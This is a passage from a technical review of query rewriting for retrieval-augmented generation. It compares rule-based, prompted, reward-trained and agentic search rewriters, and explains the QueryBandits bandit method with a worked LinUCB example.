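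The claim may still be true, and PubMed would have been a better example. It is less clear how common hand-written rules are in new systems. The 2025 survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* describes methods based on word lists as classical and contrasts them with newer ones that use language models.

Cho and colleagues didn't test hand-written rules either; all five of their static baselines are LLM prompts. A short table written by a person would have been a useful baseline, with rules such as "if the question contains a vague pronoun, disambiguate it; if it needs specialist knowledge, expand it". Comparing this table with the bandit would show whether learning the pairings works better than writing them by hand.

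### Rules against language models

Liu and Mozafari compared rules with LLMs for rewriting database queries. They counted how many of the 99 queries in TPC-DS, a standard test, each method made at least twice as fast.

| Method | Queries at least twice as fast |
|---|---|
| LearnedRewrite (a program chooses the order of existing rules) | 5 |
| Fusion (rules for merging repeated calculations) | 6 |
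| GPT-4 with a plain prompt | 10 |
| GenRewrite with GPT-4 | 21 |
| GenRewrite with GPT-3.5 | 3 |

The rules did better than GenRewrite with GPT-3.5, but much worse than the same system with GPT-4. Newer models have probably widened the gap.

The rules missed many queries because their conditions were too narrow. One query contained two nearly identical calculations that Fusion could in principle have merged. A person would see the overlap at once, but a single extra filter in one calculation kept the rule from applying.

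GPT-4 covered more cases but made more mistakes. With a plain prompt, it failed to produce a correct rewrite for 29 of the 99 queries in five attempts, and about a third of its correct rewrites ran slower than the originals. Its results also varied between runs, whereas rules give the same output every time. With a procedure for correcting errors, GPT-4 rewrote between 69 and 75 queries correctly in each of four runs, but 90 queries had a correct rewrite in at least one run.

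But consistent output isn't always correct. *LASER* (2026) compared several SQL rewriters on the 22 TPC-H queries. It judged 68% of LearnedRewrite's results equivalent to the originals, against 86% for the language model DeepSeek-R1, a difference of only four queries. LearnedRewrite reduced the average running time by 15% and DeepSeek-R1 by 50%. On a second set of queries, LearnedRewrite saved no time and DeepSeek-R1 saved 60%.

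These results may not carry over to questions in ordinary language. A developer can run the original and rewritten SQL queries and discard the rewrite if the results differ. Rewritten questions can't be checked this way, so mistakes like those GPT-4 made in SQL would be harder to catch.

### Where rules work best

Rules are most reliable when the vocabulary is closed, meaning that someone can list every term and its meaning. For example, a company's product codes may be missing from an LLM's training data, but the company can list them in a table. Unlike the LLM expansions that Abe and colleagues tested, a table lookup doesn't depend on that training data.

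Hand-written rules could also have handled both of Kotte's examples. One rule would change "2019-nCoV" to "COVID-19" for the medical collection, and another could forbid replacing "transfer" in the financial one. But someone would have to notice each problem first, and the rule against replacing "transfer" might worsen other financial searches.

Looking up a word in a table also takes almost no time or money. GenRewrite took about 30 seconds and $0.17 for one round of suggestions and corrections with GPT-4. Liu and Mozafari consider this worthwhile for database queries that run every day, but most people would not wait 30 seconds for a search to begin.

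Developers can also combine rules with an LLM. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a sample program that searches with the original question, three LLM paraphrases, an answer the LLM guessed, and any alternative names from a lookup table.

Mao and colleagues' tests suggest that keeping the original question is important, at least for prompted rewrites. When an LLM's rewrite replaced the question in the search, accuracy fell in all six tests, by 0.7 to 4.5 points. When the system combined results from the original question and two rewrites, accuracy was 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than with the original alone in four tests, about the same in one, and 0.7 points lower in the other. The answering model received five documents in every case, so the gains did not come from extra documents.

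## Rewriters trained on feedback, and models that search repeatedly

A trained rewriter can improve because its developers adjust it until its queries score better, whereas a fixed prompt or a hand-written rule stays the same after a bad search. The T5 rewriter in Rewrite-Retrieve-Read learned mainly from whether the reader answered correctly. That feedback takes a lot of work and computation, since it requires a reference answer for every question and a run of the reader for every attempt. Researchers have since tried sources of feedback that are less demanding or more informative, including ranking scores, search results, the documents themselves and the dialogue so far.

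### Learning from a ranking program

Many search systems have a second stage, called a reranker, which scores how well each retrieved document fits the question. RaFe, the system by Mao and colleagues, trains a rewriter on these scores and needs no reference answers. The rewriter is Qwen-7B, a small open model that sees only the user's question. Training has three steps:

1. Warm-up. A prompted LLM rewrites questions from public datasets, and Qwen-7B learns to reproduce some of these rewrites.
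2. Scoring. A search engine runs the remaining rewrites, and the reranker scores every document they find.
3. Feedback. Qwen-7B learns to prefer rewrites with high scores.

If q is the original question and q′ the rewrite, the score is

S(q, q′) = average of R(q, d) over the documents d found with q′

where R is the reranker. The reranker compares each document with the original question, so a rewrite that drifts tends to find documents with low scores. In one example, a model with only the warm-up turned a question about which athlete into one about which competition. RaFe's rewrite kept the athlete.

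Mao and colleagues call a rewrite good if it scores above the average for the whole training set, and bad otherwise. This test is crude because scores also depend on how hard the question is, so a clumsy rewrite of an easy question may count as good and the best possible rewrite of an obscure one as bad.

They tried three ways of learning from the labels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) makes a good rewrite more likely relative to a bad one for the same question. KTO, a related method, needs only the label for each rewrite. PPO, the algorithm that trained T5, scores new rewrites as the model produces them. All three did about equally well, and the table shows the results for KTO. The prompted rewrites come from Qwen-max, a much larger model, which also answered the questions.

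| What the system searches with | FreshQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 61.9% | 51.4% | 79.6% | 42.8% |
| Prompted rewrite instead | 57.4% | 48.6% | 78.4% | 40.9% |
| RaFe rewrite instead | 62.1% | 51.6% | 79.5% | 43.3% |
| Original question, results reranked | 62.6% | 51.5% | 80.2% | 43.2% |
| Original and two prompted rewrites, reranked | 62.3% | 51.6% | 80.8% | 45.7% |
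| Original and two RaFe rewrites, reranked | 64.9% | 52.9% | 82.0% | 46.8% |

When the rewrite replaced the original question, RaFe scored 1.1 to 4.7 points higher than the prompted rewriter but stayed within about half a point of the score for the original question, so training had mostly kept the rewriter from making results worse.

RaFe helped more when the system also kept the original question and reranked everything it found. Accuracy was then 1.4 to 3.6 points higher than with the original question alone. Some of that gain probably comes from choosing among documents from three searches. RaFe also beat prompted rewrites in the same setup by 1.1 to 2.5 points, which is a better measure of what the training added.

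Ranking scores are also quick to compute. Producing feedback for 30,000 examples took 40 minutes with the reranker and 78 hours with an LLM that answered every question, and the LLM's feedback led to slightly worse rewriters. Checking whether the retrieved text contained the answer took under a minute, but a rewriter trained that way did no better than one given only the warm-up.

Mao and colleagues did not test RaFe in a specialist field. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Docs Before Rewriting*, rebuilt it and tested it on a Chinese qualifying exam for securities professionals. The system answered 44.4% of the questions correctly with RaFe and 42.8% when the same small model rewrote them from a plain prompt. RaFe led by 0.2 points on questions about course syllabuses and by 1.1 points on questions about finance. A rebuilt version of the T5 method did slightly worse than the plain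 prompt in all three fields.

### Learning from what the search finds

The checks that worked poorly for Mao and colleagues can work very well in another form. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, using the quality of the search results as the reward:

reward = retrieval score + format score

The model receives the user's question, reasons about it in writing and then produces a query. The format score rewards it for following this layout. For PubMed, the retrieval score is based on recall, the share of the relevant papers that appear in the first 3,000 results. For factual questions, it depends on how high the first passage containing the answer ranks. Training uses PPO, again with a KL penalty.

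The table shows recall on PubMed and, for the three sets of factual questions, how often the top 20 passages contained the answer.

| Query writer | PubMed | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 10.4% | 63.0% | 76.4% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a prompt | 6.6% | 63.4% | 70.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 17.6% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 64.4% |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.1% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 72.9% |

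The PubMed result is by far the largest gain from any rewriter so far. PubMed accepts searches that combine terms with AND, OR and brackets, and a model can learn by trial and error which combinations work. Searching with the original questions found few papers, although PubMed presumably applied its hand-written rules to them too. For ordinary factual questions, the search used BM25, which only matches words, so the model had less to discover. DeepRetrieval did about as well as GPT-4o with a prompt on two of the three sets of these questions.

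Some of the gain on factual questions comes from guessing the answer. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepRetrieval put answer information from its memory into 41.5% of its queries for TriviaQA, 22.1% for Natural Questions and 4.6% for SQuAD. When they removed this information from the TriviaQA queries, most of the improvement disappeared. The rewriter had learned to search with an invented answer, as HyDE does, and this carries the same risk.

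Rewriting again helped good retrievers less. On FEVER, DeepRetrieval raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 44.2 to 66.4, but it raised the score of BGE, a retriever that compares vectors, only from 82.5 to 84.1. On HotpotQA, BGE's score rose from 70.0 to 70.1. BGE had been trained on data from both collections. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports that other rewriting methods also tended to help weak retrievers, and that every one of them lowered the best retriever's score.

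With Contriever as the retriever, DeepRetrieval gained 5.0 points on science questions and 2.5 on technology, but only 0.1 on health. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model had too little medical knowledge, or that the retriever had already reached its limit on health questions.

*Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepRetrieval's method with a fixed prompt that asks an LLM for a passage answering the question. The comparison took computing costs into account, so the untrained approach could use a stronger model, and it often matched or beat the trained rewriter. Training helped fairly consistently with BM25, but with vector-based retrievers it helped less and sometimes made results worse.

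Xu and colleagues got their best results by combining the two approaches. They used the retrieval reward to train a model, as DeepRetrieval did, but the model wrote invented passages instead of queries. So the invented passages produced with fixed prompts were a good kind of text to search with, and training could still improve them.

### Learning the documents' vocabulary

A rewriter can fail because it works without access to the documents being searched. In an example from Wang, Cao and colleagues, a person asks about "my wife and I" and a company called SUMEC, while the relevant regulation refers to "immediate family members" and "State-controlled Mixed Ownership Enterprises". Kotte's financial search failed for a similar reason when the rewriter replaced "transfer" with "rollover".

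Their method, R&R, prepares the rewriter in two stages and uses no reward.

1. Continued pretraining. The model reads the document collection and learns to predict each token from the ones before it.
2. Fine-tuning. GPT-4o receives questions together with their correct answers, works out how to get from one to the other, and lists what a person would need to look up. The small model learns to produce these lists from the question alone.

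In both stages, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(token | everything before it)

In the second stage, the sum covers only the rewrite's tokens. When a user asks a question, the rewriter receives it with an instruction and an example, but not the documents, so anything it has learned about their vocabulary is in its parameters.

The table shows what each stage contributed when Qwen2.5-7B was the rewriter and GPT-4o-mini answered the questions.

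| Training | Securities exam (accuracy) | Syllabuses (F1) | Finance (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 42.8% | 46.2% | 46.8% |
| Pretraining on the documents | 48.9% | 47.5% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's rewrites | 52.6% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Both | 62.2% | 51.7% | 50.5% |

On the exam, the system scored 9.6 points higher when its fine-tuned rewriter had also been pretrained. That was enough to lift it above the 60% pass mark, though the test had only about 270 questions. The gain was much smaller in the other two fields, where Wang and colleagues found that users' wording was already closer to the documents'.

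Fine-tuning alone helped more than pretraining alone in all three fields. GPT-4o, used as a rewriter with a few examples in its prompt and without extra training, scored 61.7% on the exam, nearly as high as R&R, and beat R&R by 3.1 points on syllabuses and 7.3 on finance. R&R brought a small model close to a large one on the exam, but a developer who can pay for the large model has less reason to use R&R.

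Pretraining seems to have taught vocabulary more than facts. When Wang and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same pretraining and tested it on the exam questions without search, its accuracy rose only from 19.6% to 20.3%. A model that knows a regulation uses the phrase "immediate family members" can find the regulation, but it still has to get the answer from the text.

The main drawback is that every collection needs its own rewriter. Wang and colleagues trained and tested each one within a single field, so they did not measure how a rewriter trained on securities law would handle course syllabuses. On AmbigQA, a set of general questions, R&R scored 62.5%, about the same as systems without a rewriter. Wang and colleagues also report that R&R does little for questions that require several steps of reasoning. Retraining is quick, taking 44 seconds per 100,000 tokens on one consumer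 graphics card. At that rate, the securities documents would take about half an hour.

### Learning from the dialogue

Suppose someone asks when the Louvre opened and then follows up with "What about the Prado?" A conversational rewriter uses the earlier turns to rewrite the follow-up as "When did the Prado Museum in Madrid open?"

*AdaRewriter* (2025) keeps the prompted LLM that writes such questions and trains a second model to score its rewrites. This scoring model learns from how well different rewrites worked in the search, and it takes both the dialogue and the rewrite as input. When the researchers removed the dialogue from its training and input, the system did significantly worse on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that change topic. A rewrite such as "When did the Prado open?" looks fine even if the user was asking about ticket prices, so the model needs the dialogue to judge it.

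A newer system, described in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026), can also revise its query after searching. The rewriter reads the dialogue and any passages it has found so far, then either restates the user's request as a complete question, tries different search words, writes an imitation of the document it is looking for, or stops. Researchers trained it first on examples and then with a reward for retrieval quality, using no human-written rewrites.

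This rewriter beat several others that had also learned from retrieval results, both on TopiOCQA and on QReCC, another set of conversations. It also worked on CAsT without further training. CAsT is another conversational search test, so the change was smaller than moving from general questions to securities law.

The most useful strategy it learned was to base its imitation documents on passages from earlier searches, which substantially improved retrieval. HyDE generates its passage before retrieving any documents, whereas a rewriter that already has a few real passages can reuse their names, dates and vocabulary.

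### Models that search, read and search again

The logical next step is to let the answering model do its own searching. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained one model to reason, write queries, read the results and answer. The steps are:

1. The model receives the question and writes down what it needs to know.
2. It writes a query between two special markers. The system stops the model there and runs the search.
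3. The system pastes the top three passages into the model's input.
4. The model reads them and either writes another query or gives its final answer. The system also stops it after a set number of turns.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. There is no separate reward for a good query, so the model learns only through trial and error that good queries tend to lead to correct answers. Training optimizes only the model's own words, not the passages inserted by the search engine. When those passages were included, average exact match fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

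One of Jin and colleagues' examples needed two searches. The question was where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" is based. The model first searched for *XXXTentacion's single "Revenge" distributed company* and found a passage saying that Empire Distribution had released "Revenge". It then searched for *Empire Distribution location*, found that the company is based in San Francisco, and gave the right answer.

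A rewriter that sees only the question could have written the second query only if it already knew the company's name. One such rewriter is Ma and colleagues' prompt for splitting questions, which generated all its searches in advance. The evidence in this example has a gap, though, because the first passage is about a mixtape called *Revenge* and the user asked about a single. The answer was correct, but it might still have failed a strict check of whether the passages supported it.

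With Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 raised average exact match across seven datasets from 30.4% with ordinary retrieval to 43.1%. The same kind of training without a search engine reached 27.6%. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 41%, which is relative to the 30.4% score and equals 12.7 percentage points.

Exact-match scores probably exaggerate the gains from better searching, because training also teaches a model to answer in the short form that the test expects. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a group that overlaps with the DeepRetrieval team, scored a similar comparison in two ways. Under exact match, Search-R1 scored 43.6% and ordinary retrieval with an untrained model scored 13.9%. The second method counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere, or if an LLM judged that it did. The scores were then 52.7% and 48.5%, which reduced Search-R1's lead from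 about 30 points to about four.

The second method is lenient towards long answers, which may mention several candidates, so the true gain could be somewhat larger than four points. The gain also varied a lot by type of question. Search-R1 led by 8.0 points on HotpotQA's multi-page questions but was 5.2 points behind on Natural Questions, where one page is usually enough.

Several other systems use the same basic design. *ReSearch* (2025) also trained a model to search without showing it examples of good reasoning. *SAGE* (2026) notes that this kind of training still depends on a supply of good questions with reliable answers. Other systems reward individual searches as well as the final answer. IG-Search, a 2026 system cited in *OASES* (2026), rewards each step for the information it gains.

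### Does a separate rewriter still help?

Search-R1 has no separate rewriter, so the answering model writes its own queries. Xu and colleagues describe query writing as the basic action that all such systems repeat. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) tested this skill separately by checking whether a model's first query on Natural Questions found a passage containing the answer. A small model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the larger model that served as a teacher for other versions.

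The s3 experiments come closest to a direct comparison. In one set, Claude 3 Haiku answered all the questions without retraining, so the methods differed only in how they found the documents. Accuracy here uses the lenient marking.

| How the system searched | Retriever | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | BM25 | 50.5% | 50.2% | 44.1% |
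| DeepRetrieval, one trained rewrite | BM25 | 64.4% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Original question | E5 | 66.5% | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| IRCoT, repeated search with a prompt | E5 | 68.0% | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Search-R1's searches | E5 | 68.1% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| s3's searches | E5 | 70.5% | 62.4% | 58.9% |

A single rewrite by DeepRetrieval, a trained rewriter, added 8.2 points to BM25's average, slightly more than s3 added to E5's. But E5, which compares vectors, did nearly as well with the original question as BM25 did with the rewrite, and it did better on Natural Questions. Anyone using BM25 could get most of the rewriter's benefit by switching to E5.

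Repeated search helped more on HotpotQA, where s3 gained 11.7 points over the original question and DeepRetrieval gained 4.3. Training also helped. Prompting a model to search repeatedly raised E5's average by 2.9 points, while s3 raised it by 7.8.

The table doesn't show whether a rewriter would improve a model that already searches repeatedly, because nobody ran DeepRetrieval with E5 or used it to rewrite questions before passing them to Search-R1. It also counts only correct answers, and Jiang and colleagues did not check whether the retrieved passages supported what Claude 3 Haiku wrote. The higher scores may well reflect fewer hallucinations, but some of the gain could come from the model correctly answering questions on which it had previously abstained.

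In one respect, s3 is itself a separate rewriter, because one model searches and another answers. Its reward is

reward = accuracy with s3's documents − accuracy with documents found by the original question

so it learns nothing from questions that a plain search could already handle. Every run begins with a search for the original question, the precaution that also worked for RaFe. The searcher needed only 2,400 training examples, against 170,000 for Search-R1, although Jiang and colleagues first had a model attempt all 170,000 to find the hard ones. The separation has a practical advantage too. A company can train its own searcher and still use a commercial model, which it can't retrain, to write the answers.

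*A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) suggests that query expansion may help models that search for themselves less than it helps people, so an extra rewriter may be less useful in future. People's searches tend to be short, ambiguous and full of typing errors, whereas these models usually write well and can already broaden or narrow a query.

### A change of subject

Search-R1 learned from general questions, and its searches did not transfer well to medicine. Jiang and colleagues tested several of the same methods on five sets of medical questions, again with Claude 3 Haiku answering and Wikipedia as the source. Average accuracy was 65.3% without search and fell to 63.5% with Search-R1's searches. DeepRetrieval reached 67.3% and s3 68.3%, though neither had trained on medical questions.

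Choosing better documents to search made a larger difference than any of these methods. With BM25 and the original question, accuracy rose from 64.6% with Wikipedia to 74.5% after Jiang and colleagues added medical papers and textbooks. On the larger collection, DeepRetrieval raised accuracy by 5.2 points on one set of medical exam questions, but lowered it by 0.4 on another and by 0.8 on questions about research papers.

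### Guessing after a failed search

A model that can search repeatedly can still guess when its searches fail. Another example from Jin and colleagues concerns a 2008 magazine article, "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?", which its author expanded into a book, *The Shallows*. The question was which award the expanded version had been a finalist for, and the correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize. The model searched three times in nearly the same words, found pages about the article each time, and never searched for the book. It then answered "National Magazine Award", which none of the passages mentioned.

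In a third example, the model had to name the director of a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. After three searches it still hadn't found the film, so it added the director Sam Peckinpah's name to the fourth query without any evidence. The results described Peckinpah's career, and the model concluded that Cochran and Teal had appeared in his film *The Wild Bunch*. Cochran died in 1965, four years before that film came out. This is a particularly harmful kind of query drift, because the model treated its own guess as something it had found.

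The reward does not discourage such guesses, because abstaining earns no more than a false answer. Kalai and colleagues found the same flaw in most tests, but here it also shapes the model's training.

More recent models are much stronger than the 7-billion-parameter one in these examples, but repetition remains a problem. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch, a model built for long searches. All ten results from the first search in a run were new, but the average fell to 7.6 for the second search, 6.6 for the third and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. The model changed its queries each time, but they stayed similar enough to bring back many of the same pages. *A Picture of Agentic Search* also found that models often return to an earlier query when other changes fail.

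### Contextual signals without a list of features

Cho and colleagues' criticism that earlier rewriters ignored contextual signals doesn't fit any of the systems in this section very well. RaFe and DeepRetrieval take the whole question as input, R&R has learned the documents' vocabulary, conversational rewriters use the dialogue, and Search-R1 uses its own search results. None is given a list of linguistic features such as negation or vague pronouns, because a language model can learn to respond to these directly from the text.

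Two of the experiments tested whether a signal helps by removing it. AdaRewriter did significantly worse without the dialogue, and R&R's exam score dropped by 9.6 points without pretraining on the documents. Both results are good evidence for a broad version of Cho and colleagues' second claim, that context should guide the rewrite. They provide little evidence about the narrower version, in which the context is the question's grammar and vocabulary.

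*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) comes closer to testing that version. One system applied HyDE to every question, while in the other a model decided case by case whether and how to rewrite. The second system found better documents on average, and on two of the tasks it led by 1.5 and 2 points. The model based its choice only on the question, so it may have used something in the wording to judge when a rewrite would help. But it could also write a different kind of query from HyDE's, and some of the gain could come from that.

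## Choosing a rewrite from the features of the question

QueryBandits, Cho and colleagues' system, uses the grammar and vocabulary of each question to choose between five rewriting prompts. Every question goes through the same loop:

1. GPT-4o tags the question for 17 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contains a negation.
2. The bandit receives the 17 tags and picks one of the five rewrites.
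3. GPT-4o rewrites the question using the prompt for that rewrite.
4. An earlier version of GPT-4o answers the rewritten question without seeing the original.
5. A program compares the answer with a reference answer and calculates a reward between 0 and 1.
6. The bandit updates its estimate of how well that rewrite works on questions with those features.

The bandit receives a reward only for the rewrite it chooses, so it has no feedback on the other four. It therefore has to try a rewrite with a lower estimated reward now and then, in case its estimates are wrong. A gambler has the same problem with a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", which is why researchers call the options "arms".

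Researchers had already used bandits to choose prompts. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2026) surveys systems that adjust a prompt's length or style to the user and the type of question. Cho and colleagues believe they are the first to base the choice on a broad set of linguistic features.

### The 17 features

Cho and colleagues chose features that linguists or AI researchers had linked to difficulty in understanding, sorted them into five groups, and provided the examples used here.

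| Group | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Words that refer back to something; several subordinate clauses | "What about that one?" |
| Situation | Mismatch with the task; hidden assumption; indirect phrasing | "Who is the musician that developed neural networks?" |
| Vocabulary | Rare words; negation; superlatives; words with several meanings | "What is the fastest algorithm?" |
| Style | Answerable; overloaded with detail; asks for an opinion; ambiguous | "Tell me about history." |
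| Content | Clear purpose; explicit constraints; named entities; needs specialist knowledge | "What was the inflation rate in the US in 2023?" |

When GPT-4o tagged 1,000 questions five times each, about 99.3% of the tags agreed. But consistent tags can still be wrong, and some of the definitions are unclear. One table defines an answerable question as one that isn't speculative, sarcastic or rhetorical, while another defines it as one with a verifiable answer. "What is the exact number of galaxies?" arguably meets the first definition, but Cho and colleagues give it as an example of an unanswerable question.

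### The five rewrites

Each rewrite has a fixed prompt:

- Paraphrase uses different words and keeps the meaning.
- Simplify removes nested clauses and uses short, concrete phrasing.
- Disambiguate replaces vague references, such as "it" or "last year", with explicit ones.
- Expand adds details that the question implies, such as a place, a period or a unit.
- Clarify terms adds a short definition after each piece of jargon.

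All five prompts tell GPT-4o to keep the user's intent or meaning. The last three also tell it to insert a placeholder instead of guessing when information is missing. Disambiguating "When did it open?" should therefore produce something like "When did [ENTITY] open?"

The placeholder prevents one kind of query drift, because GPT-4o doesn't invent a museum the user never mentioned. But the answering model still can't tell which place the user means. A conversational rewriter would look for the name in an earlier turn, and a chatbot could use the placeholder as a cue to ask the user. QueryBandits instead sends the rewritten question straight to the answering model.

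GPT-4o may not always follow these instructions. When it expanded the question about the integers between 6 and 74/5, it seems to have added that 6 should be included, which the question didn't imply.

In the main experiments, the bandit has to apply one of the five rewrites to every question, even one that is already clear.

### What right and wrong answers earn

The reward is 0.6 times the verdict of an LLM judge, plus 0.3 times a fuzzy match, plus 0.1 times BLEU-1. The fuzzy match comes from RapidFuzz, a program that compares two texts character by character and ignores the order of the words. If the reference answer is "14 March 2001", three possible answers would earn these rewards:

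| Answer | Judge | Fuzzy match | BLEU-1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was on 14 March 2001" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| "14 March 2002" | 0 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The false date gets about seven times the reward of the abstention, so the bandit has some incentive to choose rewrites that lead GPT-4o to guess. Cho and colleagues included the two text comparisons because the judge gives only 0 or 1, and they found that a bandit learns better from graded rewards.

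The fuzzy match is also lenient towards long answers. It gives a full score whenever an answer contains every word of the reference answer, even if it goes on to reject the reference answer. GPT-4o's answers averaged 158 tokens, so this could easily have happened.

The exact weights matter less, since raising or lowering the judge's weight by 0.2 changed how well the reward separated right answers from wrong ones by less than half a percent. Cho and colleagues checked the reward against 100 human-labelled examples in 2025 and against 1,000 for the 2026 version.

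All three parts of the reward need a reference answer, which a deployed system doesn't have for its users' questions. A company could train the bandit on questions with known answers and then stop the learning, or replace the reward with users' ratings. Ratings would be risky, since a user who asks for a fact often can't tell whether the answer is true. Cho and colleagues present QueryBandits as a system that learns while in use, but their experiments all relied on reference answers.

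### LinUCB, with a worked example

Cho and colleagues tested several learning algorithms. One of the best, LinUCB, keeps a separate set of weights for each rewrite, with one weight per feature. It predicts a rewrite's reward by adding up the weights of the features that the question has. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the rewrite with the highest total:

score = x·θ + α × √(xᵀA⁻¹x)

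Here x is the list of tags, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and θ is the rewrite's list of weights. The matrix A records which features were present when the bandit used that rewrite before, so the bonus is largest for combinations of features that have rarely occurred with that rewrite. A higher α makes the bandit experiment more.

After a reward r, LinUCB updates only the rewrite it used:

A ← A + xxᵀ

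b ← b + r × x

θ = A⁻¹b

The list b holds the total of past rewards for each feature. Multiplying it by the inverse of A splits the credit between features that appeared together.

The following example uses made-up rewards. It has two rewrites, simplify and expand, and two features, superlatives and constraints. α is 1, each A starts as the identity matrix, and each b starts at zero.

| Question has | Simplify scores | Expand scores | Choice | Reward |
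|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | Simplify (random) | 0.3 |
| A constraint | 0.86 | 1.00 | Expand | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.37 | 1.67 | Expand | 0.3 |
| A superlative | 1.00 | 0.71 | Simplify | |

After the first question, simplify has a weight of 0.15 for constraints. Its uncertainty bonus falls from 1 to 0.71, for a total of 0.86. The bandit hasn't tried expand yet, so expand keeps its full bonus of 1, and the bandit picks it for the second question. The reward is 0.9, which gives expand a weight of 0.45 for constraints.

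Expand then does badly on the third question, which has both features. Because expand did well on a constraint alone, LinUCB attributes most of the bad result to the superlative, and expand's weights become −0.06 for superlatives and 0.42 for constraints. On the fourth question, LinUCB chooses simplify without any evidence that it works on superlatives, because expand's weight for them is slightly negative and simplify hasn't been tried.

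Thompson sampling, which did slightly better than LinUCB overall, uses random draws instead of a bonus. For each rewrite, it draws a set of weights from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current estimates, then picks the rewrite whose drawn weights predict the highest reward. With little data, the distributions are wide, so the choice is close to random. In the example, if the rewards have a noise variance of 1, it would choose simplify for the fourth question about 52% of the time. As rewards accumulate, the distributions narrow and the better rewrite is chosen more often.

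Both algorithms add up the effects of separate features, so neither can learn, for example, that expanding a question helps only when it has both a rare word and a date. Cho and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### Why they used a bandit

Full reinforcement learning is most useful when one action changes the options for the next, as in chess. Cho and colleagues argue that most questions to a chatbot stand alone, so there are no later consequences to learn about. They also see no need to model how GPT-4o writes each token, because the bandit makes its only decision before GPT-4o begins to answer.

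These are good reasons for single questions, but they apply less well to a conversation or a series of searches, where an early rewrite can affect everything that follows. Cho and colleagues also worry that methods based on average rewards would hide differences between questions. This objection is weaker, because the T5 rewriter that Ma and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning received the full text of every question.

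The bandit's small size is a practical advantage. With five rewrites and 17 features, it has only 85 weights, which it learned from about 1,050 questions in each test. It also takes fairly little compute to run. Cho and colleagues count an average of 688 tokens per question, including 252 for the judge, which a deployed system might not use. The true average must be higher, because they count only 29 input tokens for the rewriting step, and their rewriting prompts alone are longer than that.

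### What the bandit learned

Cho and colleagues compared the learned weights to see which features favoured each rewrite.

| Rewrite | Most favourable feature | Least favourable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Answerable | Hidden assumption |
| Simplify | Indirect phrasing | Superlatives |
| Disambiguate | Several subordinate clauses | Words with several meanings |
| Expand | Explicit constraints | Ambiguity |
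| Clarify terms | Rare words | Several subordinate clauses |

Cho and colleagues suggest that a question with a date or a place becomes more precise when the rewriter adds further details. Simplifying a question with a superlative can remove the comparison it depends on. Defining rare words is an obvious choice that a person might well have written as a rule. More surprisingly, disambiguation did worst on words with several meanings. Cho and colleagues think GPT-4o may choose the wrong meaning and write it into the question.

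The table ranks features on a relative scale, so a feature at the top may still have a small effect. Some of the largest effects were of little use for choosing a rewrite. Whichever rewrite the bandit used, answerable questions scored about 17 points higher than others, and ambiguous ones scored 15 to 18 points lower. These features help predict whether GPT-4o will get a question right, but they do little to show which rewrite will make the most difference.

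Cho and colleagues caution that these correlations do not show that a feature makes a rewrite work. The bandit assigned questions to rewrites, so the rewrites were not tested on equally hard questions. Features also tend to occur together. For example, questions with constraints often name people or places too, and the names might be why expansion works.

Comparing all five rewrites on the same questions would remove the first problem. Cho and colleagues probably already have the data, because their measure of regret requires the reward of the best rewrite for every question. To test the features, they would also need pairs of questions that differ in only one feature, such as the same question with and without a superlative.

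### What the tags leave out

The bandit can't distinguish between questions with the same tags, and the tags don't describe which facts the answering model has learned. "When was Barack Obama born?" and "When was Adam Kalai born?" probably have the same tags, since each names a person and has a clear, verifiable answer. Almost any model can give Obama's birthday, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's.

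The rewriter receives the full question, so this only limits the choice of rewrite. But neither the bandit nor the rewriter receives the conversation. If a question is tagged as containing words that refer back to something, the bandit may choose disambiguation, but the rewriter won't have the context to work out what those words refer to.

Bouneffouf and Feraud suggest that bandits could replace features chosen by hand with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. An embedding would probably distinguish Obama from Kalai. But an embedding of 1,000 numbers would require 5,000 weights for five rewrites, and 1,050 questions might not be enough to learn them. The weights would also be much harder to interpret than a link between rare words and definitions.

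### Predicting how much to search

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) chooses a search strategy for each question based on its complexity. A trained T5 model classifies the question as needing no search, one search or repeated searches. "Paris is the capital of what?" should need no search, but finding out when the people who captured Malakoff came to the region around Philipsburg takes several steps.

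To train T5, the researchers tried all three strategies on sample questions and labelled each question with the simplest one that gave a correct answer. If all three failed, the researchers chose the label based on whether questions in that dataset usually needed one document or several. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5 on six datasets.

| Strategy | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
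| Never search | 48.6% | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.0% | 1 |
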